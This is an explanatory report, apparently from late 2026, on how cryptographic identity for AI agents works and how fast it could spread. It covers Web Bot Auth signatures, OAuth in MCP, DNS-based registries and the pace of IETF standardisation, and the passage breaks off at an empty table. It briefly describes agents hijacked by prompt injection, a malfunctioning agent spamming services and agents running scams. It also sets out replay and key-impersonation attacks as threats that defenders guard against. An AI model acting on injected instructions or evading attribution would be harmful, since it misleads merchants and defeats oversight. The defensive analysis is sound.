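# How quickly cryptographic identity for AI agents could be deployed at scale

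## What it means for an AI agent to have a cryptographic identity

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions on other systems for someone, such as reading websites, placing orders, sending messages and calling other companies' tools. A cryptographic identity lets those systems check where the actions come from. Whoever runs the agent holds a secret key, each request carries a value computed with that key, and the recipient checks the value before responding. Websites have proved their names to browsers this way since the 1990s. Most agents cannot yet prove who runs them, so a shop that receives an order from one usually has to guess what sent it.

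### What a shop can know about an agent's order

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users, have publicly fought over these purchases since November 2025 (Campbell, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, 2026). A lower court barred the agent from buying on Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted that order in August 2026. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that, on the court's reading, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's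 *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

When an AI agent places an order, the shop's server sees a network address, a customer account, a stored card, and perhaps a line of text in which the client names its own software. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that any attacker can send the same line. If the customer has given the agent a password, the order looks much like one the customer typed. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that businesses may struggle to tell an agent from a human in this situation.

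The shop may not know whether a person or a program placed the order, or whose program it was. It also doesn't know whether the customer wanted this item at this price, or whether hidden instructions on a web page had hijacked the agent (an attack known as prompt injection). The shop could learn from a signature whose program it was dealing with, but not what the customer wanted or whether the agent had followed those wishes.

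### Keys, signatures and certificates

A private key is a large random number that its owner keeps secret. The owner's software uses it to compute a public key, which the owner can give to anyone. Computing the private key from the public key is assumed to be infeasible, and the scheme is secure only if that assumption holds.

To sign a message, the owner of a private key computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, message). The recipient then runs Verify(public key, message, *s*) and gets yes or no. If anyone has changed the message, even one digit of a price, the answer is no. A yes shows only that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message.

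Many agents carry weaker credentials. An API key is in effect a long password that a program sends with its requests, and a bearer token works for whoever presents it. NIST points out that neither proves identity, and that people often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs. By contrast, an agent that signs its requests never sends its private key, so a recipient or an eavesdropper gets nothing they could use to sign a new request.

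The recipient still has to know whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, such as a web domain. The organisation that issues it, a certificate authority (CA), first checks that the applicant controls the name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of the CAs they trust. Their makers maintain these lists under published rules, an arrangement called a root programme, and can remove a CA that breaks the rules. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a signature with a public key, confirms that a certificate links that key to the bank's domain name, and traces the certificate to a CA on its list.

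Agents have no equally settled chain of trust. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) surveyed vendors' products for issuing and checking agent identities and found that the products use incompatible credential formats and different roots of trust.

Even with a complete chain, cryptography cannot establish that an ID's author is trustworthy. A fraudster can register a domain and get a valid certificate for it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues list trust in the author as one of four conditions for relying on an agent's ID. The other three are that the ID arrives unaltered, that its claimed author is its real author, and that it belongs to the agent making the request. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and signatures protect against false authorship. Tying the ID to the right agent takes a further step, which is to bind it to that agent's outputs.

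### Four things an identity can name

People who say that an agent "has an identity" may mean any of four things, and a shop would use each differently.

| Identified | In the shop's order | Use to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The model and release behind the agent | Looking up known faults and test results |
| Running instance | The one session placing this order | Telling a hijacked session from healthy ones |
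| Operator | The company or person that runs the agent and holds its signing key | Knowing whom to contact or block |
| Principal | The customer for whom the agent acts | Knowing who pays and whose instructions count |

Identifying an agent by its software is the least specific option. One way to do this is with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, but every agent started from the same release has the same fingerprint. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) therefore classes the hash as a "partial identifier", which can sort agents into groups but can't distinguish individual agents. The difference matters because instances of one model behave differently when their users give them different instructions, and an attacker may hijack only one of them. Standards engineers are still working out this distinction. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify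 an AI Agent?*, described a discussion at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols, about how imprecisely existing login standards have distinguished software from instances.

A single credential can identify the model, the instance, the provider and the user who delegated the task. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal, includes a sample token for an email assistant with separate fields for each. Otsuka and colleagues also distinguish the trained model from the configured agent built on it, which includes instructions and access to tools. They locate most identity-related vulnerabilities in the configured agent, since an attacker can inject instructions or steal credentials without tampering with the model.

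In the Amazon dispute, the operator is Perplexity and the principal is the shopper. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop with their own key is both, which complicates privacy because identifying the operator also identifies the principal.

### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. Delegation means passing part of one's own authority to another. Of the three, agents place the heaviest demands on delegation, because they do nearly everything on someone else's behalf.

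South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has permission for the particular action. In their example of buying a flight, a user could paste card details into the agent's instructions and ask it to keep to a budget, but the budget would then hold only if the model follows its instructions and nobody tricks it. They would rather have the booking service store the card, authenticate the agent, and enforce a spending limit itself.

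Knowing who is making a request is not enough for a service to decide whether to grant it. Flanagan points out that the name of the software reveals very little about what it should be allowed to do, and that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

When an agent logs in as its user, the service's records show only the user. With proper delegation, they show both the user and the agent. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes how this works inside a company. The agent first obtains a token for the user, then exchanges it for a second token in which the company's login system has added the agent's name. If that agent hands part of the job to another agent, the next exchange adds the new agent's name, so the final token contains the whole chain. The permissions should also shrink at each step, because otherwise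 an agent asked only to compare fares could also be able to buy tickets. For this reason, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives.

A credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave, as Otsuka and colleagues observe, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

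### Three settings

How hard all this is depends on who controls the two ends of the connection.

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for login protocols, South (2025) judged that existing tools work well when one organisation runs the agent, the systems it uses and the login service between them. The main tool is OAuth, the standard used when you let an app see your calendar. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) limited a planned project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to enterprise uses at first, and left external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later phase.

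Agents also connect to tools and data that other organisations provide, most often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its first design had no authentication, and its developers later added OAuth. Because any agent might try to connect to any tool without prior arrangement, MCP allowed clients to register themselves and collect credentials automatically. South's white paper calls this a critical security flaw, because it produces large numbers of anonymous clients that hold credentials but have no link to an accountable developer or company.

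On the open web, an agent may not be registered at all. An agent that drives a browser uses the same pages and buttons as a person, and South considers the two nearly impossible to tell apart. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard by which an automated client signs its web requests, is meant to address this. For payments on the open web, a merchant who has never dealt with the agent also needs evidence that the principal agreed to the purchase, as well as the operator's name.

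A company can give all its agents identities with one management decision, but doing the same on the open web takes thousands of decisions by parties who have never dealt with one another. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also expect adoption to be harder between organisations than within them, because different actors may pick incompatible protocols.

### Three measures of deployment

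Three fractions measure how widely agent identity is deployed. The signing share is the fraction of agent traffic that carries a valid signature. The verifying share is the fraction of services that check signatures. The enforcing share is the fraction of services that treat unsigned agents worse, for example by slowing them down or refusing their orders. An announcement that a large AI company now signs its agents' requests is little evidence that services check the signatures. Agent identity is deployed at scale when most agent traffic is signed, most services check signatures, and enough services treat unsigned agents worse that an operator loses something by not signing.

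Suppose agents send 1,000,000 requests a day, spread evenly over 1,000 websites. Two big operators send and sign 800,000 of them, so the signing share is 80%. One intermediary checks signatures for 300 of the sites, so the verifying share is 30%. Only 20 sites penalise unsigned agents, so the enforcing share is 2%. The intermediary then checks 240,000 signatures a day, which covers 24% of all agent requests. Of the 200,000 unsigned requests, 4,000 are penalised, so an operator who prefers to stay anonymous can do so without penalty at 98% of sites.

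The share of services that enforce signing can understate how much agent activity enforcement covers. If the 20 enforcing sites are the biggest shops and take half of all agents' purchases, 2% of services covers half of the buying. The signing share tends to be too high because it leaves out unsigned agents that pass for people. Counting 500,000 requests from such agents in the example would lower the share from 80% to 53% (800,000 out of 1,500,000). Sites also can't penalise unsigned agents that they don't recognise as agents.

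When few parties check signatures, there is also little reason to sign. Chan and colleagues note in the infrastructure paper that agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them. Tools for undoing an agent's mistakes, by contrast, help their first user straight away.

### The safety case and the privacy objection

Safety researchers were proposing agent identifiers by January 2024. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes them, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs, as ways for governments and the public to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are being used. Its argument starts with attribution. If an agent is reported to be running financial scams and its transactions carry an identifier, a regulator can look up the company that deployed it and ask that company to investigate the agent or shut it down.

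*IDs for AI Systems* illustrates incident response with an agent that malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading services. Each service can block the agent, but it then moves on to others. If it presents the same ID everywhere, the complaints all reach the deployer, who can see that they concern one agent and stop it at the source. In a companion example, where a network of sub-agents makes scam calls, Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might only save investigators time, and that users could avoid IDs by running their own agents. They recommend limited experiments, focused on areas such as financial transactions and contact with real people, and want services to stay open to agents without IDs.

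Revocation, the withdrawal of a credential so that services stop honouring it, would make it possible to stop an agent through its identity. It is also the least finished part of agent identity. South's white paper finds no clear, immediate way for a user to withdraw authority that has passed down a chain of agents in tokens that services can check offline. As a stopgap, it suggests credentials that work for a fixed number of operations, which limits the damage an agent can do before the revocation takes effect.

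The main objection is that identifying agents could compromise their users' privacy. Chan and colleagues acknowledged in the visibility paper that if agents take over a wide range of human activities, information about agents may amount to information about their users. They added that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much of the activity passes through a few deployers. Governments or deployers could abuse this access.

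In Flanagan's example, a browsing history might show that someone visited several airline websites, while an agent's instructions might show that the same person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview their employer does not know about. No single company in the transaction needs all of that information, but an identifier that stays the same across services would let somebody assemble it.

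How much a signature reveals depends on which of the four things it identifies. If it identifies only a large operator, it reveals little about any one of that operator's millions of users. But if someone runs an agent on a laptop under their own key, the operator is the user, and every signed request links that person's name to what they were doing. There are partial remedies. Chan and colleagues stress in the infrastructure paper that an agent can be linked to a legal identity without making that identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when required, for example by a criminal investigation. Cryptographic methods also let an agent prove a single fact, such as that it has permission to see a medical record, without revealing who it is. South says it is still a significant challenge to fit these methods into existing identity standards.

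## How a signed agent request works and what it proves

Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign the requests it sends to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adopted in September 2026. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

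Websites already try to recognise bots, mostly by network address or by the name the software sends, which is easy to copy. Addresses are harder to fake, but little ties a rented cloud server's address to the company renting it, and buying dedicated addresses is slow and expensive. An agent could set up a password with a few partner sites, but not with every site on the web. Meunier and Major therefore wanted a scheme that needs no prior arrangement between the agent and the site.

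### Setting up the keys

The operator first generates a key pair. Meunier and Major forbid using a shared secret instead, because then either side could have produced a signature. They also recommend a separate key pair for each agent that the operator wants sites to tell apart.

The operator then publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed path on its own web domain. Each entry holds the key, its type, a label and often the key's start and expiry dates. The label is a hash of the key, so a website can check the label by recomputing the hash.

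Websites fetch the directory over HTTPS, so the domain's ordinary web certificate shows that the keys came from that domain. Web Bot Auth therefore needs no new certificate authorities. An operator with a working website already has the domain and certificate, and mainly has to add the directory file and some signing code.

### One request, field by field

Suppose a shopping agent run from assistant.example requests a kettle's product page from shop.example at noon UTC on 1 December 2026. It adds three headers, which are lines of information sent with a web request. Signature-Agent gives the address of the keys for checking the signature, Signature-Input lists what the signature covers and the signature's parameters, and Signature contains the signature.

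| Field | Value in the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Method and path | GET, /kettles/42 | Asks for the kettle's page |
| Host | shop.example | Names the site |
| Signature-Agent | The HTTPS address of assistant.example | Tells the shop where to find the public key |
| Signature-Input: components | Site name and Signature-Agent | Lists the parts of the request that the signature protects |
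| Signature-Input: created | 1796126400 | Gives the time of signing, in seconds since 1970 |
| Signature-Input: expires | 1796126700 | Ends the signature's validity five minutes later |
| Signature-Input: keyid | The key's label | Picks one key from the directory |
| Signature-Input: tag | web-bot-auth | Separates this signature from ones made for other purposes |
| Signature | 64 bytes, encoded as text | Lets the shop check all of the above except the method and path |

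To make the signature, the agent's software writes a short text with one line for each covered component and a last line that repeats the terms in Signature-Input. It signs this text with the private key. The last line includes the expiry time, so changing that time invalidates the signature.

### How the shop checks it

When the request arrives, the shop, or an intermediary acting for it, does the following:

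1. It reads the three headers and checks the tag.
2. It looks in its cache for a key with this label from this directory address.
3. If it has none, it fetches the directory. It refuses to follow redirects, and gives up if the file is too large or too slow to arrive.
4. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key.
5. It checks that the signature has not expired.

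In the second step, the shop has to match both the label and the address. Suppose a scammer publishes a key at scam.example and the shop caches it. The scammer then signs a request with that key but names assistant.example as the source. A shop that searched its cache by label alone would find the key, accept the signature and attribute the request to assistant.example, even though it had never fetched assistant.example's directory.

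A request is verified if every check succeeds and invalid if the signature, key or timing is wrong. If the shop couldn't obtain the key, the request is unverified. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat that result as one clue among others, since the operator's directory may be down.

The shop keeps its copy of the directory for as long as the operator allows, which is a day in Meunier and Major's example. During that time, it checks further requests using only local computation. If a later fetch fails, the shop keeps the old copy, because otherwise an outage at one operator would disable all of that operator's agents at once. If the fetch succeeds and a key is no longer in the directory, the shop stops accepting that key.

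### Replacing a key

To replace a key, the operator publishes a new key beside the old one, starts signing with the new key, and later removes the old one. Sites recognise the agent by the address of its directory, which stays the same, so the agent keeps its reputation.

Removing a stolen key from the directory is a slow way to deal with theft. Even if the operator removes it within a minute, a site that has just saved a one-day copy of the directory will accept the thief's signatures for almost 24 hours. Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism, and operators have no channel for warning sites. Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only faster remedy, but these do little against a thief who can keep signing new requests with the stolen key.

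### What a valid signature proves

The signature in the example proves that someone who holds a key published at assistant.example signed the covered parts of the request. It does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether it has permission to do what it asks. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. A site can recognise assistant.example across requests and slow, allow or block them, knowing that nobody else can easily use its name.

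A site can't learn anything from a missing signature, since most web requests don't have one. Meunier and Major let each site decide whether to treat unsigned requests worse, so the signing and verifying shares could both rise while the enforcing share stays the same.

Several additions are meant to fill the gaps. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose a card on which an operator makes its own claims about its identity, the agent's purpose and how many requests to expect. Cloudflare says in *The age of agents* that it validates the signatures of agents that run in remote browsers and also requires those agents to comply with its policy.

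In that arrangement, the browser company signs the requests while an end user directs the agent, so a shop may see one signer for a very large number of customers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the general problem as intermediaries hiding the user from the server. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act on a single account behind a shared agent.

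Two companies can also sign the same request. If Alice's agent uses another company's remote browser, the browser's signature can cover the agent's. The shop can then tell that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate specification.

Cloudflare has argued that sites also need to understand visitors' intent and behaviour to decide what to allow, because they want some bots and don't want some humans.

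### Replay

A valid signature also doesn't show that a request is new. Someone who gets a copy of a signed request, perhaps from a proxy or a server log, can reuse the signature until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.

How much an attacker can do with the copy depends on what the signature covers. The example signature covers only the shop's site name and the address of the keys. For five minutes, an attacker could attach it to any request to shop.example, including an order for a hundred kettles, and the shop would attribute that request to assistant.example. The signature would fail at any other shop because the site name would differ.

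If the agent also signs the method, the attacker can only fetch pages, not submit orders. If it signs the path too, the attacker can only fetch that one kettle's page. An order needs further protection, because the attacker could keep the method and path but change the quantity in the request body. To prevent this, the agent has to sign a hash of the body. The attacker could still resubmit the identical order unless the shop requires a number that the agent uses only once (a nonce) and rejects repeats.

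Meunier and Major require only the minimum because each of these protections has a drawback. An agent can't hash a body until it has all of it in memory, and most automated traffic only reads pages anyway. Fresh signatures don't compress the way repeated ones do. A site that rejects repeated nonces needs a record that all its servers share. An agent can therefore follow the standard while signing very little. A site can refuse such a request and ask for a stronger signature, and shops that rely on Web Bot Auth for purchases would need to do so.

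### OAuth for tools and private data

Web Bot Auth suits an agent visiting a site it has no arrangement with. If the agent requests a user's private files, the service also needs evidence that the user agreed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth for this, although its *Authorization* (2026) makes it optional.

The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts MCP, explains the process with the example of a desktop assistant requesting a document from a file store. The assistant first sends the request without credentials. The file store refuses it and directs the assistant to its authorisation server, which handles logins and issues tokens. The assistant opens that server's page in a browser, where the user logs in and approves the request. The server sends back a one-time code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. The exchange also requires a secret that the assistant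 created before the login, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it. The assistant then attaches the token to every request, and the file store checks that the authorisation server issued the token for that store.

The authorisation server must also identify the software making the request. MCP's developers have deprecated the automatic registration that South's white paper criticised, though older systems can still use it. They now recommend the method in Parecki and Smith's *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (2026), in which the client uses a web address as its ID. The server fetches a file from that address, which lists the client's name and the places where the server may send codes. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the ID inside the file to match the address exactly. Web Bot Auth can use keys from the same kind of file, so an operator could publish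 one file for both systems.

OAuth in MCP is better evidence that a user gave permission than of which program is using that permission. Its access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who copies one can use it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) limits the damage by recommending short-lived tokens and forbidding servers to accept tokens that weren't issued for them. It also warns that metadata files alone can't prevent impersonation when the client runs on the user's computer and receives its authorization code at a local address.

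### Workload identities inside an organisation

A company controls the machines its own agents run on, so it can check the software directly. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, relies on this. When a program starts, an identity service on the machine identifies it, for example by its system account or the image it started from. The service then gives the program a short-lived certificate with a name inside the company's "trust domain", the set of systems that trust the same issuer. Certificates renew automatically, and developers don't have to leave passwords in configuration files. But an outside shop has no reason to trust the company's internal issuer.

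Another limitation is that runtime credentials expire, as Ihsanullah (2026) notes in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*. If an agent signs a financial report and then shuts down, an auditor may need to know months later which company was responsible for the report and which key was active when it was signed.

### Names in the domain name system

DNSid, Ihsanullah's proposal, gives each agent a domain name and publishes a record for it in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The record identifies the company or person accountable for the agent and points to that party's key, the agent's own key, a status page and a log. Both keys sign the first log entry, so a company can't claim an agent without the agent's key. Later entries record key changes, retirement and revocation, and nobody can rewrite earlier entries without being detected. The auditor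 would look up the report's date in this log. A shop dealing with a live agent would check the status page, and couldn't count the agent as verified if the page was unavailable.

Ihsanullah works for Identity Digital, a domain registry company that would benefit if every agent needed a domain name. The practical case for DNS is still reasonable, since nearly every connected system can already look up names and there are established procedures for ownership disputes.

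The Agent Name Service (ANS) also starts from domain names. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch the service, and Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the specifications as drafts under active development. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Huang, Habler and Sheriff, 2026) describes a design in which a registration authority automatically checks that an applicant controls a domain. The agent then receives an ordinary web certificate and a second certificate that identifies its exact version, and the authority records the registration in a public-style append-only log. Clients can choose among three levels of checking. Bronze checks the certificates, Silver also compares them with certificate data in DNS, and Gold adds a check of the log.

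Naming each version helps investigators identify which release caused a problem, but it creates work. In the registry described in GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale*, even a minor update requires a new name, a revocation of the old certificate and a new log entry. An operator that updates 20 agents every week would use 1,040 names a year. With Web Bot Auth, the same operator could make those updates without changing its key directory.

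### Credentials for companies and customers

A merchant can't tell from a domain name whether a company legally exists or whether a customer approved a purchase. This information can be provided in a verifiable credential, a signed statement about a person, company or agent that the holder can present to anyone who trusts the issuer. For example, the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks use to identify companies, is also available as a signed digital credential. An agent could present its operator's credential together with a signed mandate from its principal.

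kaizencode (2026), in *Intégrer une identité vérifiable à un agent Claude Code*, sets this up for a single coding agent. The developer creates one identifier for the principal and another for the agent, and hosts a file for each on a web domain. The principal's private key stays on the developer's computer, while the agent's key goes into a separate credential manager. The setup also includes a signed mandate and a proxy. All this is manageable for an enthusiast, but a shop would gain nothing from it until the shop had software that understood the mandate.

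### Anonymous bot authentication

Web Bot Auth assumes an operator is willing to identify itself in public. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) worry that sites would use this identification to discriminate against individual bots. They propose letting a bot prove that somebody has vetted it without revealing which bot it is.

An organisation called an anchor vets the bot's operator, for example by checking that it is a registered company or charging it $100, and then issues a signed endorsement. On its first visit to a site, the bot shows that it holds a valid endorsement by using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the statement being proved. The site, or a service working for it, then issues a credential that allows a limited number of requests. The site learns which anchor vetted the bot, but it can't use the credential to identify the bot or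 link its visits.

A bot could use one endorsement to collect many credentials from the same site. To prevent this, the proof contains a value tied to the site's name and the current time window. A second attempt in the same window would produce the same value, and the site would refuse it. Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computation, so the bot makes one for each site and then uses the credential, which takes less computation.

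Sites can limit each bot's traffic this way, but they can't block a particular bot or audit its behaviour. If registration is cheap, an operator can also register repeatedly to multiply its allowance. Anonymity would also remove much of the safety case for agent identity, because a regulator tracing a scam could learn which anchor had vetted the agent, but even the anchor couldn't match the request to a customer. Anonymous authentication therefore seems better suited to agents that read pages than to agents that spend money. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their design has not yet had significant security analysis.

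### What each party must install, run and pay for

The IETF's *WG Action*, the charter of the Web Bot Auth working group, notes that new authentication methods can add to the burden on bots and websites. An operator can set up a single key directory that serves all the sites its agents visit. A website that checks signatures itself has to maintain a cache, protect itself against malicious directory addresses and decide what to do with each result. An intermediary can do most of this once for all its customers and pass on the results. That is probably the fastest way to raise the share of websites where signatures are checked, but it would concentrate checking in a few companies, and the group is chartered to avoid architectural bottlenecks.

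| Party | Installs | Keeps running | Pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent operator using Web Bot Auth | Signing code and safe key storage | Key directory and key replacement | Domain, hosting, computation for each signature |
| Website that checks signatures itself | Verification code | Key cache, limits on fetches, rules for each result | Engineering time, computation, delay on first contact |
| Website behind an intermediary | Little or nothing | Rules for signed and unsigned agents | Any fee the intermediary charges |
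| Intermediary | Verification code across its network | Shared key cache and a trusted channel to each site | Computation for all its customers' traffic |
| MCP client developer | OAuth code and safe token storage | Metadata file at a fixed address | Hosting and engineering time |
| MCP tool provider | Token checks | An authorisation server, its own or a supplier's | Login service and support for users |
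| Company using SPIFFE | Identity software on its machines | Internal certificate issuer | Staff time and servers |
| Operator using ANS or DNSid | Registration and signing software | DNS records, keys, status and log entries | Domains, certificates, registry or log services |
| User of verifiable credentials | Credential manager | Identifier files and current mandates | Hosting and any issuer's fees |
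| Anchor for anonymous authentication | Software to issue endorsements | Vetting of operators | Staff time, perhaps recovered through fees |
| Site accepting anonymous bots | Software to check proofs and issue credentials | Usage limits and a record of used endorsements | Computation, or a service that does the work |

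## How long standards bodies take

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. Some companies already build on it, but it may change after they do. How much this delays agent identity depends on how long the IETF takes to finish a standard and whether anyone waits for it.

### From draft to published standard

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, but it has no official standing and expires after six months unless its authors post a new version. If a draft attracts interest, its supporters can ask for a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, which manages the IETF's technical work, then decides whether to charter a working group. The charter sets out what the group will write, what is outside its scope, and when its documents are due.

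The working group next decides whether to adopt a draft. After adoption, the group controls the text, and the original authors become editors who record what the group agrees. When the text looks finished, the chairs issue a last call for objections within the group. A second last call then goes to the whole IETF, the steering group reviews the document, and the IETF publishes it as a numbered RFC.

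The IETF works by "rough consensus", which means the chairs judge whether the group has dealt with the objections instead of counting votes. A few persistent and well-informed critics can therefore hold up a document for a long time. Even friendly comments take months to work through. In July 2026, a draft on credentials for running programs was in last call with comments only on details, and according to the IETF meeting notes its editors hoped to finish by November.

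### Sixteen months to adoption

The first Web Bot Auth proposals appeared in May 2025. The IETF held a BoF (an exploratory meeting) in Madrid in July, and its steering group approved a charter on 23 October. According to the history in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the main specifications were due at the steering group by 30 April 2026, a little over six months later.

The charter for the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025) passed easily, with six members voting yes and six recording no objection. One supporter, Mohamed Boucadair, suggested that somebody first write down where and under what conditions the existing ways of recognising bots fail.

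Twelve days after the approval, the new group met in Montréal and got stuck on roughly that point. The IETF (2025) minutes show Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asking what problem the group was solving before they would discuss documents. The chairs dropped the planned presentations. By the end, David Schinazi, one of the two chairs, said they had perhaps "jumped the gun" and should have held another BoF, because many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

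Much of the argument was about what signing would do to the web. Daniel Gillmor imagined a consumer group's bot that checks what prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices or block it. He also thought that fakers and websites would keep trying to outwit each other whatever the IETF did, so the overall effect might be a fast lane for well-resourced companies. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good proxy for behaviour, which is what websites care about. Mark Nottingham, who had presented the original case for the work in Madrid, found some properties of identity attractive but accepted that reputation builds up over time and could favour established bots.

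Objections also came from outside the IETF's meetings. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026), which defends automated access because it supports tools for finding, preserving and analysing public information.

On 13 April, less than three weeks before the specifications were due, the Web Bot Auth working group was still working on use cases (IETF, *Web Bot Auth WG Virtual Interim*, 2026). Its July agenda allotted 40 minutes each to the signing draft and Rescorla's anonymous alternative (IETF, 2026). The group adopted the signing draft on 1 September, sixteen months after the first proposals and four months after it was due to be finished. The draft still had to go through last call, review and publication.

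The delay was partly useful, because the design improved over the nine earlier versions listed in Meunier and Major's changelog. In Montréal, Jonathan Hoyland had warned that anyone can publish somebody else's public key at their own address. The adopted draft makes every signature cover the address where the signer's keys are, which limits what an impostor can do with a copied key. Some of the changes made extra work for early users. Meunier and Major changed the format of one header midway, and the draft still includes old-format examples for developers who haven't migrated.

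The history of HTTP Message Signatures, the IETF standard that Web Bot Auth builds on, gives some idea of how long the remaining work on Web Bot Auth could take. *HTTP Signatures draft published at IETF* announced the standard's first draft in May 2013 on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list. The draft became a working-group document in April 2020, as *Signing HTTP Messages* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2020), and an RFC in February 2024. A working-group phase of the same length would put Web Bot Auth's publication in mid-2030. It should be quicker, because it reuses the older standard's signatures and mostly adds a way to find keys. But anyone who objected in Montréal can object again at last call, which could delay publication.

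### Discovery and delegation

Two related proposals reached the IETF in 2026, and they fared differently.

Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN) is about how a client finds an agent and learns how to contact it. At its BoF in July, speakers disagreed about nearly everything, including whether the internet's name system was the right tool and whether discovery made sense without a way to establish trust. Jonathan Rosenberg called discovery across the whole internet unsolvable and wanted it excluded. The IETF (2026) minutes end with the responsible director, Éric Vyncke, unsure whether there would be a working group, but one was formed three months later. The charter in the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) covers discovery within local networks, within single organisations, and between parties that already trust each other. It excludes searching the wider internet and managing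 agents' identities. DAWN got through quickly because it dropped the disputed parts, so it won't settle how a shop can tell who runs an unfamiliar agent that contacts it.

A harder problem is tracing what agents did, and on whose authority, when they act across several services. This is the part of agent identity that investigators would most want. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a BoF in May, and the IETF declined in July. In September, supporters revised *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), which was still an individual draft, and in November AUDIT got its BoF in San Francisco. The IETF agenda barred presentations of solutions and set aside half an hour to debate scope and charter. Web Bot Auth took over thirteen months to get from its BoF to an adopted draft. At that pace,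 AUDIT would have an adopted draft around the end of 2027.

### Routes outside the IETF

NIST, the US standards agency, has tried to speed up the use of existing standards. Its February 2026 concept paper on agent identity, which put enterprise uses first, drew more than 600 responses. NIST followed it in August with a post on the weaknesses of API keys and bearer tokens. The project would most likely produce a worked example, built with vendors, that shows companies how to fit existing login standards together. That could save a company's engineers months of work, but it can't supply a protocol that the IETF hasn't finished.

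The Model Context Protocol (MCP) went much faster, reaching its third version of authorisation within a year. Anthropic released it in November 2024 with no required authentication. The March 2025 specification added OAuth, a June revision separated the server that holds the tools from the server that issues access tokens, and a November revision introduced metadata files that client software uses to identify itself.

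A small group of maintainers could make those decisions without having to persuade sceptics, and they had little to invent because OAuth had been an IETF standard since 2012. They also shipped mistakes, such as the automatic registration that they later deprecated. The IETF has no power to correct these mistakes. At a July 2026 BoF, the chairs said that a new group could coordinate with MCP but not direct it, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*.

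Comparing the IETF with MCP is a little unfair to the IETF, because its decisions may be harder to avoid. A developer who dislikes MCP's rules can connect tools some other way, but if most large websites come to expect signed requests, archivists and researchers will have to accept the result whether or not they took part in the IETF's work. The argument in Montréal was largely on their behalf.

### Was publication the bottleneck?

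Earlier internet security standards also took years to finish, but people often began using them before the final text existed.

| System | First specification | Final specification | Time between | Early public use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
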